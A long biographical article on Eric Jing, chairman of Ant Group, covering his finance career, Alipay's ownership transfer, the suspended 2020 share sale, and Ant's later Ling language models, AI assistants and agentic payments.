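# Eric Jing: from Alipay finance chief to chairman of Ant Group

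## Education and finance career, 1994 to 2015

Eric Jing (Jing Xiandong, 井贤栋) is a Chinese business executive and the chairman of Ant Group, the Hangzhou company that runs the payment app Alipay. According to Singapore FinTech Festival's *Eric Jing*, he has chaired the company since April 2018 and was its chief executive for two periods between 2016 and 2025. He was still chairman on 1 December 2026, when he met the Communist Party secretary of Anhui province to discuss Ant's business there, according to Yicai's *安徽省委书记李乐成与蚂蚁科技集团董事长井贤栋举行工作会谈* (2026). Jing rose through corporate finance jobs, first at soft-drink companies and then at Alibaba Group, the e-commerce company that created Alipay.

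Alibaba started Alipay in 2004 to help strangers trade online. Buyers had little reason to pay before the goods arrived, and sellers had little reason to ship before they were paid. Alipay held the buyer's payment in escrow and released it to the seller once the goods arrived. Ant Group's *H Share IPO*, its October 2020 prospectus for a planned share sale, traces the whole business back to this escrow service.

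Ant Group is a separate company from Alibaba, although the two have always been close. It took control of Alipay in 2011, adopted the Ant name in 2014, and operated as Ant Financial until it became Ant Group in July 2020. Alibaba owned 33% of Ant at the time of the prospectus.

### Degrees and early employers

Jing earned his first degree from Shanghai Jiao Tong University in 1994. His official biographies differ on the subject. The World Economic Forum's *井贤栋* and the Boao Forum's *Eric Jing* (2016) both give economics, while the Singapore FinTech Festival biography gives engineering, from the university's College of Economics and Management. The Ant Group prospectus lists a bachelor's degree "with a major in technology and economics", which probably explains the discrepancy, since that phrase could be shortened to either subject. The prospectus deserves the most weight of the four because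 Ant's directors, including Jing, accepted responsibility for its accuracy, but it doesn't specify whether the degree itself was in engineering or economics.

Jing received an MBA in 2005 from the University of Minnesota's Carlson School of Management. He was in the third class of an executive programme that Carlson ran in Guangzhou with Lingnan College, part of Sun Yat-sen University, according to Lingnan College's *听从内心,成就他人* (2017). The University of Minnesota China Center's *Eric Xiandong Jing 井贤栋* lists him as chief financial officer of PepsiCo's Guangzhou business from 2004 to 2006.

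The sources give much less detail about the ten years between Shanghai and Pepsi. The prospectus and the Boao Forum biography both mention only that Jing held management positions in several Coca-Cola bottling companies across China, without naming the bottlers, dating the jobs or describing the work. *Going Public?*, an October 2016 report by the Chinese technology outlet TMTPost, credits him with 20 years in financial management and operations, which would put the start of that work at around 1996.

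In a commencement speech at Carlson in May 2017, Jing recalled having two offers some time after his MBA, one from a Fortune 500 company, which he called "a safe bet", and one from Alibaba. All he knew about Alibaba was that it was a technology company with a mission to make business easier. He was describing his own successful decision to new graduates ten years later, so the account may be flattering. The dates of his employment are firm. He worked at Alibaba.com Limited from January 2007 to August 2009, first as senior finance director and then as vice president in charge of finance. Several shorter biographies place these jobs at Alibaba Group, but the prospectus more precisely names Alibaba.com Limited as his employer.

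### Finance chief at Alipay

In September 2009 Jing moved to Alipay as senior vice president and chief financial officer. Lucy Peng (Peng Lei), one of Alibaba's founders, became Alipay's chief executive in January 2010, according to China Daily's *Management team* (2010). Peng had taught at a university for five years and then worked in marketing and customer service at Alibaba, so it seems likely that she relied on Jing for the financial side, although neither has described how they divided the work.

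Alipay launched its phone app in 2009, a faster card-payment service called Quick Pay in 2010, and payment by QR code in 2011. In 2010 it also began selling small insurance policies to shoppers on Taobao, Alibaba's consumer marketplace, to cover the cost of returning unwanted goods.

It is hard to establish what Jing personally did in these years. Jack Ma, Alibaba's founder, listed Jing's jobs in an October 2016 email to staff, which TMTPost printed in full. The list includes a spell "at the User Department" that the official biographies leave out. Ma wrote that Jing had surprised the company with new achievements in every post, and Peng, in her reply, praised his rigour and fairness. But both were writing to mark a promotion, and neither mentioned a particular decision Jing made as finance chief.

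### The transfer of Alipay

The biggest dispute during Jing's time as finance chief was over who owned Alipay. In 2010 the People's Bank of China, the central bank, issued rules requiring non-bank payment companies to have a licence. This was awkward for Alipay because China considered it foreign-owned. Its parent, Alibaba, was a Cayman Islands company 43% owned by the American internet firm Yahoo.

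Ma solved the problem by moving Alipay into a Chinese company, Zhejiang Alibaba E-Commerce. Ma owned 80% of this company and a colleague, Simon Xie, owned the other 20%. Despite the company's name, Alibaba owned none of it. According to Marbridge Daily's (2011) summary of Ma's account, Zhejiang Alibaba bought 70% of Alipay in June 2009 for 167 million yuan and the remaining 30% in August 2010 for 165 million yuan.

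Alibaba still controlled Alipay through contracts after selling its shares. In this structure, called a variable interest entity, one company directs another and takes its profits by contract, without owning its shares. Ma then ended the contracts too. Caixin's *Getting to the Bottom of the Alipay Dispute* (2011) reports that he did so without the approval of Alibaba's board and over shareholders' objections. The later end of the contracts is presumably why Ant's prospectus dates the change of control to 2011, even though the shares were sold earlier.

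Yahoo disclosed the transfer in a securities filing on 10 May 2011 and protested that it had gone ahead without the board's knowledge or approval. Ma replied within days that the move was "legal and 100 percent transparent" (*Alibaba head rejects Yahoo! protest over pay unit*, 2011). At a conference in June, he said that the board had discussed the option for three years (Nakashima, *Alibaba CEO*, 2011). Alipay had received its licence on 26 May, in the first group of companies to get one. By that date, Yahoo's share price had fallen 13% since the disclosure (AP, *China grants Alibaba payment system license*, 2011).

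The quarrel was over whether the board knew about the transfer and whether the transfer was necessary. Ma argued that it was necessary because the central bank required full domestic ownership. Alipay made a similar argument in a statement summarised in Marbridge Daily's *Alibaba Transfers Ownership of Alipay to Domestic Firm* (2011), adding that the move would keep domestic financial data secure. However, according to Sinocism's excerpt from Duncan Clark's book *Alibaba*, the rules still allowed companies with foreign funding to apply, though through a longer procedure.

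Alibaba's own later defence was also more modest than Ma's. When it prepared to list its shares in 2014, it argued that the transfer had let Alipay obtain its licence "without delay" and without harm to Alibaba's shopping sites. This was a reasonable argument. PYMNTS, a payments news site, noted from the same filing that the central bank had written no guidelines for foreign-owned applicants, and that an unlicensed Alipay would have been in trouble after September 2011. But a real risk of delay is not the same as a legal prohibition. The timing also weakens Ma's defence, because the first 70% changed hands in June 2009, before the central bank had issued the rules. His defenders can reply that officials had been debating foreign ownership since 2005 and that he saw where the debate was heading.

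Caixin's editorial *How Jack Ma's Mistake Damaged China's Market* (2011), published at the height of the affair, treated the transfer as a breach of contract and property rights, the foundations of a market economy. Even a good regulatory motive would not refute this criticism if Alibaba's shareholders had never agreed to the transfer.

Jing joined Alipay three months after the first sale. The second sale, the end of the contracts and the licence all came while he was chief financial officer, and Marbridge Daily mentions him by name and title in its June 2011 item on Ma's explanation. As finance chief, he probably played some part in the sale of the company's shares and in its licence application. But the accounts of the dispute treat the decision as Ma's, and none credits Jing with the plan or the price. Ma also defended the decision as his own.

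### Yu'e Bao

In the summer of 2013, Alipay launched Yu'e Bao, which made it a major company in savings as well as payments. Users kept money in their Alipay accounts between purchases, where it earned nothing. Yu'e Bao let them move it into a money-market fund, which pools savings and lends them out for short periods at low risk. The fund paid a return, and users could still spend the money immediately.

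Many customers barely noticed that they had become investors. Liu (2016), in *Will Ant Financial Become Wildly Successful Like Taobao?*, describes a recent graduate, four months into his first job, who transferred money from his Alipay account and realised only later that he had bought a financial product. Much of the fund's appeal came from how easy it was to invest. By 2020 it was the largest money-market fund in China.

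Money-market funds were not new when Yu'e Bao launched, and the Peking University law professor Liu Yan starts from this point in an essay on the fund's first year, 刘 (2018), in *余额宝*. In her analysis, Yu'e Bao confronted Chinese banks all at once with three challenges that banks abroad had faced separately over about forty years: money-market funds, accounts that combined investing with paying, and the internet.

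Her essay also describes how quickly the early excitement faded. After a year the return had dropped to 4%, below what many banks' own investment products were paying, and the fund's growth in the second quarter of 2014 was a small fraction of its growth in the first. Measures of its liquidity had also begun to decline. This matters because a fund that promises instant access has to find cash whenever its customers want it, even when some of its own loans are not yet due.

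A finance chief handles problems of this kind, and Jing held that job when Yu'e Bao launched. He joined the board of Alipay's parent company a few months later, in October 2013. The prospectus credits the idea to the company rather than to any individual, and in his 2016 email Ma credited "Peng Lei and her team" with Alipay's growth from payments into loans, insurance and investment. Jing was a senior member of that team, but the evidence does not show that he created Yu'e Bao.

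### The creation of Ant

By 2014 Alipay's parent company, Zhejiang Alibaba E-Commerce, was selling loans, insurance and investments, and its name no longer described its business. In June it changed its registered name to one that translates as Ant Small and Micro Financial Services Group. Ant Financial launched publicly in October, with Peng as chairman and chief executive and Jing as chief operating officer. The same month Jing became a director of Hundsun Technologies, a Shanghai-listed company in which Ant had an interest.

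When the company changed its name, Ma and Xie moved their direct shares into an investment partnership, Hangzhou Junhan, which then held about 58% of Ant. A second partnership, Hangzhou Junao, had owned the other 42% since January 2013. The 2020 prospectus lists Jing as a partner in Junao, so at some point he acquired a personal interest in the company he was helping to run.

Ant and Alibaba also had to settle what they owed each other after the events of 2011. They signed an agreement in 2014 and completed a restructuring of their relationship in February 2015 (Alibaba Group, 2015). The agreement allowed Alibaba to acquire 33% of Ant, which it did in September 2019. Alibaba paid about 12.1 billion yuan for the shares, and Ant paid Alibaba about 12.2 billion yuan for intellectual property and other assets, both at 2014 values. Because the payments nearly cancelled out, Alibaba in effect exchanged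 technology and trademarks for its stake in the owner of its former payment arm.

Jing became president of Ant in June 2015. That month Ant also signed the first agreement in a funding round that raised 19.2 billion yuan and valued the company at 260 billion yuan, or about $43 billion. The buyers included China's national social security fund. Ma's company had paid 332 million yuan for Alipay, little more than a tenth of one percent of Ant's 2015 valuation. Ant was by then a far larger business than Alipay had been in 2010, so the two figures are not directly comparable, but the difference helps explain why Alibaba's shareholders had been so angry.

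Jing's career in finance would have suited him to a fundraising on this scale, although the prospectus does not record who negotiated it. TMTPost describes only the public side of his new job as president. Peng seldom appeared at events, so Jing gave most of the interviews, and he was already the company's usual public face when he succeeded her as chief executive in October 2016.

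## Chief executive, chairman and the halted share sale, 2016 to 2023

### Two promotions

Ant announced on 8 October 2016 that Jing would replace Peng as chief executive, and he took over on 16 October. Peng stayed on as executive chairman, responsible for strategy, talent and company culture, while Jing ran the company day to day, according to NDTV's *Alibaba's Ant Financial Shuffles Management, Names New CEO*.

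Taking Ant public looked like Jing's first big task. BloombergQuint's *Jack Ma’s Ant Financial Names New CEO to Oversee IPO in 2017* reported that Ant was preparing to list in Hong Kong in 2017, although the company said it had not chosen a date or place. CLSA, a Hong Kong brokerage, thought Ant was worth at least $75 billion. Jing's background suited the plan, and Caixin's *Alibaba's Ant Financial Appoints New CEO* (2016) called him a "veteran fundraiser".

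Ma himself pointed to Jing's record, telling staff he had once believed that "a CFO cannot be a good CEO" and that Jing kept proving him wrong. The Bloomberg article also credited Jing with driving Yu'e Bao and overseeing Ant's small loans and credit scoring. It gave him more credit for the fund than Ma did, but didn't explain the basis for the claim.

Ant did not list in 2017. In April 2018 Peng left to concentrate on Lazada, Alibaba's e-commerce company in Southeast Asia, and Jing became executive chairman as well as chief executive (Soo, *Ant Financial executive chairman Lucy Peng steps down to focus on Lazada*). According to China Banking News, Ma called it the most important leadership change in Ant's history, made for continuity and "even more importantly for transformation". Jing held both posts for the next 20 months.

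### Expansion abroad

Under Jing, Ant expanded overseas mainly through local partners. A payment app needs licences, bank connections and shops that accept it, and a domestic company can usually get these more easily than a Chinese newcomer. The World Bank's profile of Jing lists Paytm in India, KakaoPay in South Korea, Ascend Money in Thailand, Mynt in the Philippines and Emtek in Indonesia. It gives a total of 800 million users for Ant and its partners, including Alipay's users in China.

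Ant also tried to enter the American market by buying MoneyGram, a US money-transfer company. It agreed to the purchase in January 2017 but abandoned it a year later, after the US government committee that reviews foreign investments for security risks refused to approve it. By 2020 Ant had slowed its American expansion because of tension between the US and China, and was working with nine payment start-ups elsewhere in Asia, according to Fortune (2020).

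Much of the money for this expansion came from a fundraising in mid-2018. Investors paid 21.8 billion yuan for shares in China and $10.3 billion for shares in Ant International, the group's overseas arm, according to the Ant Group prospectus. The deal valued the whole company at $150 billion, two and a half times its April 2016 valuation. The foreign buyers included the Singaporean state investors GIC and Temasek, Canada's public pension fund and the American private equity firms Carlyle and Silver Lake. Ant used their money to invest and form alliances overseas, repay offshore loans and buy intellectual property from Alibaba.

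The foreign investors' shares carried no votes. Ant had agreed to exchange them one for one for Hong Kong shares when it listed, so these investors had a particular interest in the listing going ahead.

### Seats on other boards

Jing joined Alibaba's board in September 2016, a month before he became Ant's chief executive. The prospectus gives that date, but an older World Bank profile gives August.

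He also sat on the board of Paytm. It is unclear when he joined, but he had resigned by July 2021, as Paytm prepared to list its shares, according to an Indian company filing cited in Business Today's *Paytm parent rejigs board ahead of IPO; Ant's Douglas Feagin replaces Xiandong* (2021). His departure seems to have had more to do with his nationality than with him personally. *Chinese nationals step down from Paytm board ahead of IPO* (Srivastava, 2021) reports that every Chinese director left at about the same time, while the shareholdings did not change. Ant kept its seat and gave it to Douglas Feagin, an American executive.

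The World Bank profile also lists Jing as chairman of MYbank, the online bank backed by Ant that lends mainly to small businesses using largely automated credit decisions, but it gives no dates. His biography in Ant's October 2020 prospectus doesn't mention the MYbank post, but this is poor evidence that he had already left, because the biography also omits the Paytm seat he held until 2021.

### Simon Hu's term as chief executive

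Jing was chief executive from 2016 to 2025, except between December 2019 and March 2021, when Simon Hu (Hu Xiaoming) held the job. Hu, a former banker, had run Alibaba's cloud-computing business before becoming Ant's president in 2018.

The World Bank profile lists Jing as chief executive "since October 2016" without mentioning this gap. It also uses the company's old name, Ant Financial, so it may date from before Hu's appointment.

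Jing remained executive chairman during Hu's term, and Hu reported to him. Hu ran Alipay and digital finance in China, while Jing oversaw the international and "smart technology" businesses. In a memo obtained by the South China Morning Post (*Alibaba announces management reshuffle*), Jing told staff that he needed to give more time to Ant's global strategy.

In the year to June 2020, international payments were still only about half of one percent of Ant's total, at 622 billion yuan compared with 118 trillion yuan in mainland China. When regulators stopped the share sale later that year, their objections concerned lending in China, which was Hu's side of the company. But Jing, as chairman, had signed the letter to investors that opened the prospectus.

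### How the share sale stopped

Ant planned to sell about 11% of the company and list in both Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020. Chen and Frost (2020), in *Shanghai stock exchange to suspend $35 billion listing for Ant Group*, described the sale as potentially the largest initial public offering in the world. The offer price valued Ant at about $310 billion, more than any one of China's four big state-owned banks, according to McGregor (2020), in *China’s markets welcome homegrown tech*.

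China's securities regulator approved the Hong Kong part of Ant's share sale on 16 October. Eight days later, Ma spoke to bankers and regulators at the Bund Summit in Shanghai. *Jack Ma is the poster child of Chinese tech* (Elegant and Chandler, 2020) recounts his criticism of the "outdated supervision" of finance. Ant went ahead with the sale, and Hong Kong investors could apply for shares from 27 to 30 October.

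On Monday 2 November, the central bank, the banking and insurance regulator, the securities regulator and the foreign exchange administration summoned Ma, Jing and Hu to a joint meeting. China Daily named the participants but gave no details of the discussion, and there is no public account of anything Jing said there.

The Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day. It told Ant that the company might no longer meet the listing conditions or disclosure requirements because of changes in financial technology regulation. Ant then suspended the Hong Kong listing. Its announcement, *Suspension of the H Share Listing* (2020), cited the new regulatory environment and the regulators' interview with its "ultimate controller", executive chairman and chief executive. The interview with Jing was therefore part of the formal reason for the suspension, although neither Ant nor the exchange accused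 him of anything.

Alibaba's shares fell sharply on 4 November, according to The Vibes' *Ant Group's shock IPO suspension hammers Alibaba shares* (2020). That day Ant began refunding applicants, without interest, under a notice that Jing signed as executive chairman (Ant Group, *Suspension of the H Share Listing and Refund of Application Monies*, 2020).

### The objection to Ant's lending

The regulators' main objection was that Ant arranged an enormous amount of lending while bearing little of the risk. Chen and Frost reported that regulators had warned that Ant would face the same limits on capital and borrowing as banks. Those limits exist because a lender needs its own money to cover losses when borrowers don't repay.

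In his letter in the prospectus, Jing told investors that Ant was "not a financial institution" but a technology company that helped banks serve ordinary people and small businesses. By June 2020 customers owed about 2.1 trillion yuan on loans arranged through its platform, with 1.7 trillion in consumer credit and 0.4 trillion in small-business credit. Ant's own lending subsidiaries held only about 2% of this. Partner institutions had funded the rest, or Ant had packaged it into securities and sold them to investors. Some of the partners' money came from MYbank, which was connected with Ant.

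Suppose a shopper borrows 10,000 yuan through Alipay for a year, and the loan follows the platform average, with all the outside money coming from a bank. Ant finds the customer and supplies the technology for judging the risk. The bank decides for itself whether to lend and puts in 9,800 yuan, while Ant puts in 200. The bank also pays Ant a fee based on the size of the loan. The prospectus doesn't give a single rate, but at an assumed 3% the fee would be about 300 yuan.

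If the shopper repays nothing, the bank loses 9,800 yuan. Ant loses 200 yuan, but if it has already collected its fee, it still makes about 100 yuan overall. Ant's policy was not to guarantee these loans, so the bank could not recover its loss from Ant. This gave Ant much more reason to arrange as many loans as possible than to worry about whether borrowers would repay.

Ant responded that about 100 banks used its platform, that each made its own lending decisions, and that a bank that kept losing money could leave. Ant also argued that it reached customers whom conventional banks served badly because those banks had no branches nearby or too little information to judge a very small loan. But the threat of banks leaving would put pressure on Ant only after losses appeared, and a recession could cause losses at many banks at once. The regulators therefore had good reason to want Ant to risk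 more of its own money.

Draft rules that the authorities published on 2 November, the day of the meeting, would have required this by making online lenders fund at least 30% of each loan they made jointly with a bank. In the example above, Ant's share would rise from 200 yuan to 3,000, ten times its fee. A 30% share of all 2.1 trillion yuan of lending would be about 630 billion yuan, compared with about 42 billion under the existing arrangement. This overstates the likely effect, since the rule covered only joint loans, but it shows why a company that investors had valued as a technology business suddenly looked more like a bank. The share sale would have raised at least 221.1 billion yuan, according to Yicai Global's *Bourses Halt Ant's Blockbuster IPO Days Before Trading Debut*.

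### Prudence or politics

Liu Junhai, a law professor at Renmin University, told Yicai Global that the suspension had a fair, legitimate and predictable legal basis. Without it, buyers would have paid for shares based on a prospectus that new rules were about to make out of date, which is a good reason to stop a sale, even very late.

Critics saw the suspension as punishment for Ma's speech. The China Project's *Ant Group IPO suspended after Jack Ma criticizes regulators* (2020) linked the two events in its headline but acknowledged that the exact reasons were unclear. The timing supports the critics. Ant's lending model was already known, and the prospectus disclosed the 2% figure. The securities regulator approved the Hong Kong sale on 16 October but took part in the meeting on 2 November, and Ma's speech was the most conspicuous event between those dates.

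However, anger at Ma can't explain everything that followed. Regulators also wrote new rules for Ant's competitors, and by March 2021 people familiar with the matter expected Tencent, which owns the rival payment service WeChat Pay, to be the next target, according to Fortune's *Ant Group CEO Simon Hu resigns for personal reasons* (2021). The draft lending rules were published nine days after the speech and probably took longer than that to prepare. Most likely, regulators already wanted to restrain Ant's lending and the speech affected when and how publicly they acted, though no official has confirmed this.

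### Jing's return and the restructuring

Hu resigned as chief executive and left Ant's board on 12 March 2021, citing personal reasons, according to a person familiar with the matter. Jing immediately became chief executive again and remained chairman, holding both posts until Cyril Han succeeded him as chief executive in 2025. Michael Norris, an analyst at the Shanghai consultancy AgencyChina, told Bloomberg that Hu's arrival and departure were both closely connected with the planned listing.

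Jing's new task was almost the opposite of the one he was given in 2016. Ant had agreed with regulators to become a financial holding company, which would subject it to capital requirements similar to those for banks and checks on its owners, and require it to apply for new licences. The plan removed much of the reason to value Ant as a technology company. Francis Chan, an analyst at Bloomberg Intelligence, estimated that Ant's value might fall about 60% from $280 billion. That would have left it worth roughly $112 billion, less than the valuation at which the 2018 investors had bought their shares.

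Control of Ant also had to change. The Junhan and Junao partnerships together still owned just over half of its shares. A small company called Hangzhou Yunbo cast the votes for both but had no right to any profit from the shares. In August 2020 Ma sold 22% stakes in Yunbo to Jing, Hu and Fang Jiang, an Alibaba founder on Ant's board, for about 2.2 million yuan each. Ma kept 34% and, under an agreement among the four, still had the final say.

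Ma gave up that control in January 2023. Ant ended the voting agreement and reorganised the votes, which cut his share from about 53% to about 6%. After that, no shareholder controlled the company, alone or with others. The change reduced Ant's dependence on one outspoken founder, but it also delayed a new attempt at a listing. Shanghai's STAR Market, where Ant had planned to sell its mainland shares, only lists companies whose controller has not changed in the past two years.

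In July 2023 regulators fined Ant $984 million for violations in areas such as corporate governance, consumer protection and anti-money-laundering rules, according to *Ant Group’s President Han to become CEO in March* (2024), a Reuters report carried by Business Recorder. Ant could afford the fine, as the same report put its net profit for January to March alone at $1.04 billion. As chairman, Jing shared responsibility for the company's governance, but the fine was for the company's conduct, and the report does not attribute any particular violation to him.

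## Ant's turn to large AI models and a new chief executive, 2023 to 2026

### Machine learning before language models

Ant used machine learning, software that learns patterns from examples, for years before it built a language model. One early use was fraud detection. When someone pays through Alipay, the company has only a moment to decide whether that person owns the account. Its software compares the payment with the account's usual activity and stops or checks it if it looks wrong.

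MYbank applied the same idea to lending. It advertised its small-business loans as "3-1-0": three minutes to apply, one second to approve and zero human reviewers. A noodle shop might have no property to offer as security, but it often had years of sales records that software could use to estimate the chance of repayment. Automation also made very small loans worthwhile, because a loan officer's time could easily cost more than the interest on a few thousand yuan.

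These systems produced a score or a yes-or-no decision, and Ant eventually learned whether each result was right. A large language model, trained on huge amounts of text, can write, answer questions and reason in words. It can do many more tasks than the earlier systems, but its mistakes are often harder to spot.

### From Bailing to "AI First"

Ant confirmed in June 2023 that it was developing its own large language model. China requires companies to get clearance from the authorities before opening such services to the public, and Ant's first model, Bailing, received it in November 2023. Jing was both chief executive and chairman at the time.

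Ant called its strategy "AI First" while Jing was still chief executive. In December 2024, Bloomberg (2024) listed AI as one of Ant's three priorities, alongside the Alipay app and faster growth abroad. According to a staff letter later that month, summarised in Pandaily's *Ant Group Announced Organizational Restructuring*, Ant would continue the AI First policy.

Ant launched its main consumer assistants later, under a new chief executive. It released a health app called AQ in June 2025 and a general assistant, LingGuang, that November. It renamed AQ "Ah Fu" in December 2025.

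### The handover to Cyril Han

On 8 December 2024, the 20th anniversary of Alipay, Jing, 52, told staff that Cyril Han (Han Xinyi), 47, would replace him as chief executive on 1 March 2025. He said that "a younger generation of leaders" was taking on strategic responsibilities and that they "know the future better" (Chen, 2024, *Ant President Cyril Han to Take CEO Role at Chinese Fintech Giant*).

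Han's career also resembled Jing's, as both had come from Alibaba and served as finance chief before becoming chief executive. Han worked at Alibaba for three years and helped with its 2014 share listing in New York, then joined Ant that year as senior investment director. He became finance chief in 2020 and president in March 2024.

Han took charge of all of Ant's businesses and daily management but continued to report to Jing and the board. Jing said he would concentrate on supporting Han and the management team.

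Ma also spoke at the anniversary, a rare appearance after the halted share sale. He told staff that AI would bring changes "far beyond the imagination" over the next 20 years, according to a transcript described in *Jack Ma pushes AI drive in rare speech since Ant crackdown* (Chen, 2024). Jing, however, explained the handover in terms of generations of leaders, and the published excerpts of his email don't mention AI.

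Han began reorganising before he took over. On 23 December he divided much of the company into a Digital Payment group and an Alipay group, each with a president who would serve for six months before rotating.

### How the Ling models work

Ant's main family of language models is called Ling, the English name for Bailing. *Every FLOP Counts* (Ling Team, March 2025) describes two of the models. The larger, Ling-Plus, has 290 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) but uses only 28.8 billion of them, about 10%, on any one piece of text.

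It can do this because it uses a design called mixture of experts. A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and passes each token through many layers of calculation. A conventional "dense" model uses every parameter in a layer for every token. A mixture-of-experts model replaces one large block of the layer with many smaller networks, called experts. A router scores the experts for each token, and only the highest-scoring ones run.

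The layer then adds up the results, giving more weight to experts with higher scores:

output = p₁E₁(h) + p₂E₂(h) + …

Here h is the layer's numerical representation of the token, E₁(h) is the first chosen expert's result, and p₁ is that expert's score. If the router picks two experts with scores of 0.5 and 0.3, the layer adds half of the first result to three-tenths of the second and skips the other experts. Ling models also have a shared expert that processes every token and handles general skills, so the others can specialise.

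Early in training, the router can send most tokens to a few experts, so the rest learn very little. To prevent this, the Ling Team made the router's choices partly random at first and then gradually reduced the randomness.

### Training on cheaper chips

*Every FLOP Counts* attracts interest mainly for the training costs it reports. The Ling Team argued that a company could train a large model without relying on the best chips, which were scarce. The paper's two examples of such chips were Nvidia's H100 and H800, which American export controls had already barred Nvidia from selling to China.

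The team estimated that training Ling-Plus on one trillion tokens would cost 6.35 million yuan on premium chips and about 5.08 million on lower-grade ones. The difference of 1.27 million yuan matches the 20% saving reported in the paper. At those rates, Ling-Plus's full training run of nine trillion tokens would cost about 57 million yuan on premium chips and 46 million on lower-grade ones.

The premium figure looks realistic. As a rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per active parameter per token, which comes to about 1.7 × 10²³ operations for this model on a trillion tokens. The paper lists its premium chip at 27.5 yuan an hour, with a top speed of 989 trillion operations a second. At that speed, training would take about 48,500 chip-hours and cost 1.33 million yuan. The team's estimate therefore implies that the chips ran at about 21% of their top speed, which is plausible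 for a large mixture-of-experts model spread across many machines.

The saving is harder to check because the paper's headline comparison doesn't specify the mix of chips. The paper lists four cheaper types, identified only by letters. At top speed, one of them costs about 32% less per operation than the premium chip, but the other three cost between 15% and 38% more. To save 20%, Ant would have had to rely heavily on that one type or run the others much closer to their top speed.

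The estimate also covers only computing, not the extra engineering work needed to move a training run between different chips. The team found that tiny differences in precision between chips could build up into noticeably different results. Being able to use whatever chips it could get probably mattered more to Ant than the 20% saving.

### The trillion-parameter models

In October 2025 the Ling Team introduced Ling-1T, a model with one trillion parameters, in *Every Activation Boosted*. Each of its mixture-of-experts layers has 256 experts plus a shared one, and each token uses eight of the 256 plus the shared one, or 3.5% of the layer's experts. Each token uses a higher share of the whole model's parameters, 5.1%, because some other parts run for every token.

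The team estimated that a dense model would need about seven times as much computation to perform equally well. The evidence for small models is good, since Ling-mini-2.0, which uses 1.4 billion parameters per token, matched dense models with just under 10 billion. The claim is less certain at a trillion parameters, because the team derived its formula from experiments on models with at most 28 billion.

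Ring is Ant's family of models for step-by-step reasoning. The Ling Team's *Every Step Evolves* (2025) describes how the team built Ring-1T from the same base as Ling-1T. The model first learned from long worked solutions. It then attempted each problem eight times, in subjects such as mathematics and programming, and automatic checkers marked the answers. Training then made attempts like the successful ones more likely.

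The software that generated the answers and the software that trained the model calculated slightly different probabilities for the same token. These differences grew over time and could ruin the training, so the team ignored any token for which the two probabilities differed too much. If the generating software gave a token a 10% probability and the training software gave it 60%, the ratio was six, above the upper limit of five, and the token had no effect on training.

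Ring-1T scored 93.4% on AIME 2025, a difficult American school mathematics competition. It also reached silver-medal level on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad problems, solving four of the six and partly proving another. These results were impressive for an open-weight model, whose parameters anyone can download and run. But according to the paper, other companies' models had already scored 100% on AIME.

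### Smaller models and finance

Several of Ant's 2026 releases were much smaller than Ling-1T and used fewer parameters per token.

| Model | Date | Total parameters | Active per token | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ling-Plus | March 2025 | 290 billion | 28.8 billion | 9.9% |
| Ling-1T | October 2025 | 1 trillion | 51 billion | 5.1% |
| Ling-2.6-flash | April 2026 | 104 billion | 7.4 billion | 7.1% |
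| Ling-3.0-flash | July 2026 | 124 billion | 5.1 billion | 4.1% |
| Ling-3.1-flash | September 2026 | 560 billion | 25 billion | 4.5% |
| Ling-3.2-air | November 2026 | 124 billion | 5.5 billion | 4.4% |

Using only a small share of a model's parameters for each token saves computation but not memory, since any expert might be needed for the next token. According to TechNode's *Ant Group open-sources 560-billion-parameter Ling-3.1-flash AI model* (2026), the parameters of Ling-3.1-flash took up about 534 gigabytes and needed eight high-end chips. Ant cut this to 292 gigabytes and four chips by storing some of the parameters less precisely.

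The model closest to Ant's original business is Ling-3.0-flash-Fin, which Ant made by training Ling-3.0-flash further on financial data. Ant released the weights publicly on 10 September 2026 and said the model is meant to find official figures, reason across documents, update valuation spreadsheets and draft research reports (Ant Group, 2026).

At the same time, Ant published a test called FinFIRST, with help from bankers at China International Capital Corporation. It has 123 research tasks and scores both a model's answer and how the model reached it. This is sensible for financial research, where a correct number from an unreliable source is still a problem. However, Ant made both the test and the model, so a good result is weaker evidence than one on an outsider's test.

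*Ling-3.0-flash-Fin*, Ant Group's documentation for the model, says the model is competitive with much larger general models. It also warns that the model needs more validation on long, complex work, and that professionals should review its main assumptions, valuations and investment conclusions.

Ant released its newest Ling model, Ling-3.2-air, on 24 November 2026. It accepts text, images and video. IT之家's *蚂蚁Ling-3.2-air模型发布并开源* (2026) compares it with Ling-3.0-flash-VL, the previous version for images and video. The score on SWE-bench Pro, a test of fixing problems in real software projects, rose from 26.4 to 58.3. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions, it rose from 22.0 to 31.4. On a test of work with professional documents, the share of tasks that the model got completely right nearly doubled to 16%, which is still far too low for unsupervised office work.

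### Ah Fu and LingGuang

Ah Fu helps people understand medical test results, keeps their health information together and connects them with hospitals and doctors. It had more than 100 million users by June 2026, according to National Business Daily's *蚂蚁集团董事会换届* (2026).

In September Han gave more detail about Ah Fu's users in a speech covered by 紫牛新闻's *蚂蚁韩歆毅：AI的价值最终要由真实增长来检验* (2026). About 55% lived in China's third-tier or smaller cities, nearly 30% were elderly, and roughly one consultation in six took place between midnight and 6 a.m. Han argued that AI could make good medical services easier to get. The figures suggest that Ah Fu reaches people who have trouble seeing a doctor, but they don't measure the accuracy of its advice or its effect on users' health.

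LingGuang is a more general assistant that answers questions and builds small apps on request. In October 2026 Ant was testing a version that remembers users over time and acts without new instructions, according to TechNode's *Ant Group tests personal-agent upgrade for its LingGuang AI assistant* (2026). One test involved changing a travel plan after a flight delay. This would make LingGuang an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks as well as answering questions.

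### Agentic payments

Agents matter a great deal to Ant because they may need to pay for things. In an agentic payment, an AI agent starts or completes the payment for a person or business. For example, someone might ask an agent to order lunch, and it would choose a restaurant, place the order and pay through Alipay.

Alipay had processed 300 million of these payments by June 2026, National Business Daily reported. Alipay has more than a billion users, so that is fewer than one payment for every three users. Ant had also just launched Ah Bao, an AI version of Alipay.

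On 11 September Han said in a speech, reported in 第一财经's *蚂蚁集团CEO韩歆毅：智能体商业的ChatGPT时刻已经到来* (2026), that the "ChatGPT moment" for agentic commerce had arrived. He also admitted that customers wanted to use agents but found few good services, while merchants hesitated to build them because they saw few customers. His claim therefore looks premature, since ChatGPT did not need merchants to reach a mass audience. At the conference, Alipay announced an annual 10-million-yuan prize fund to encourage developers.

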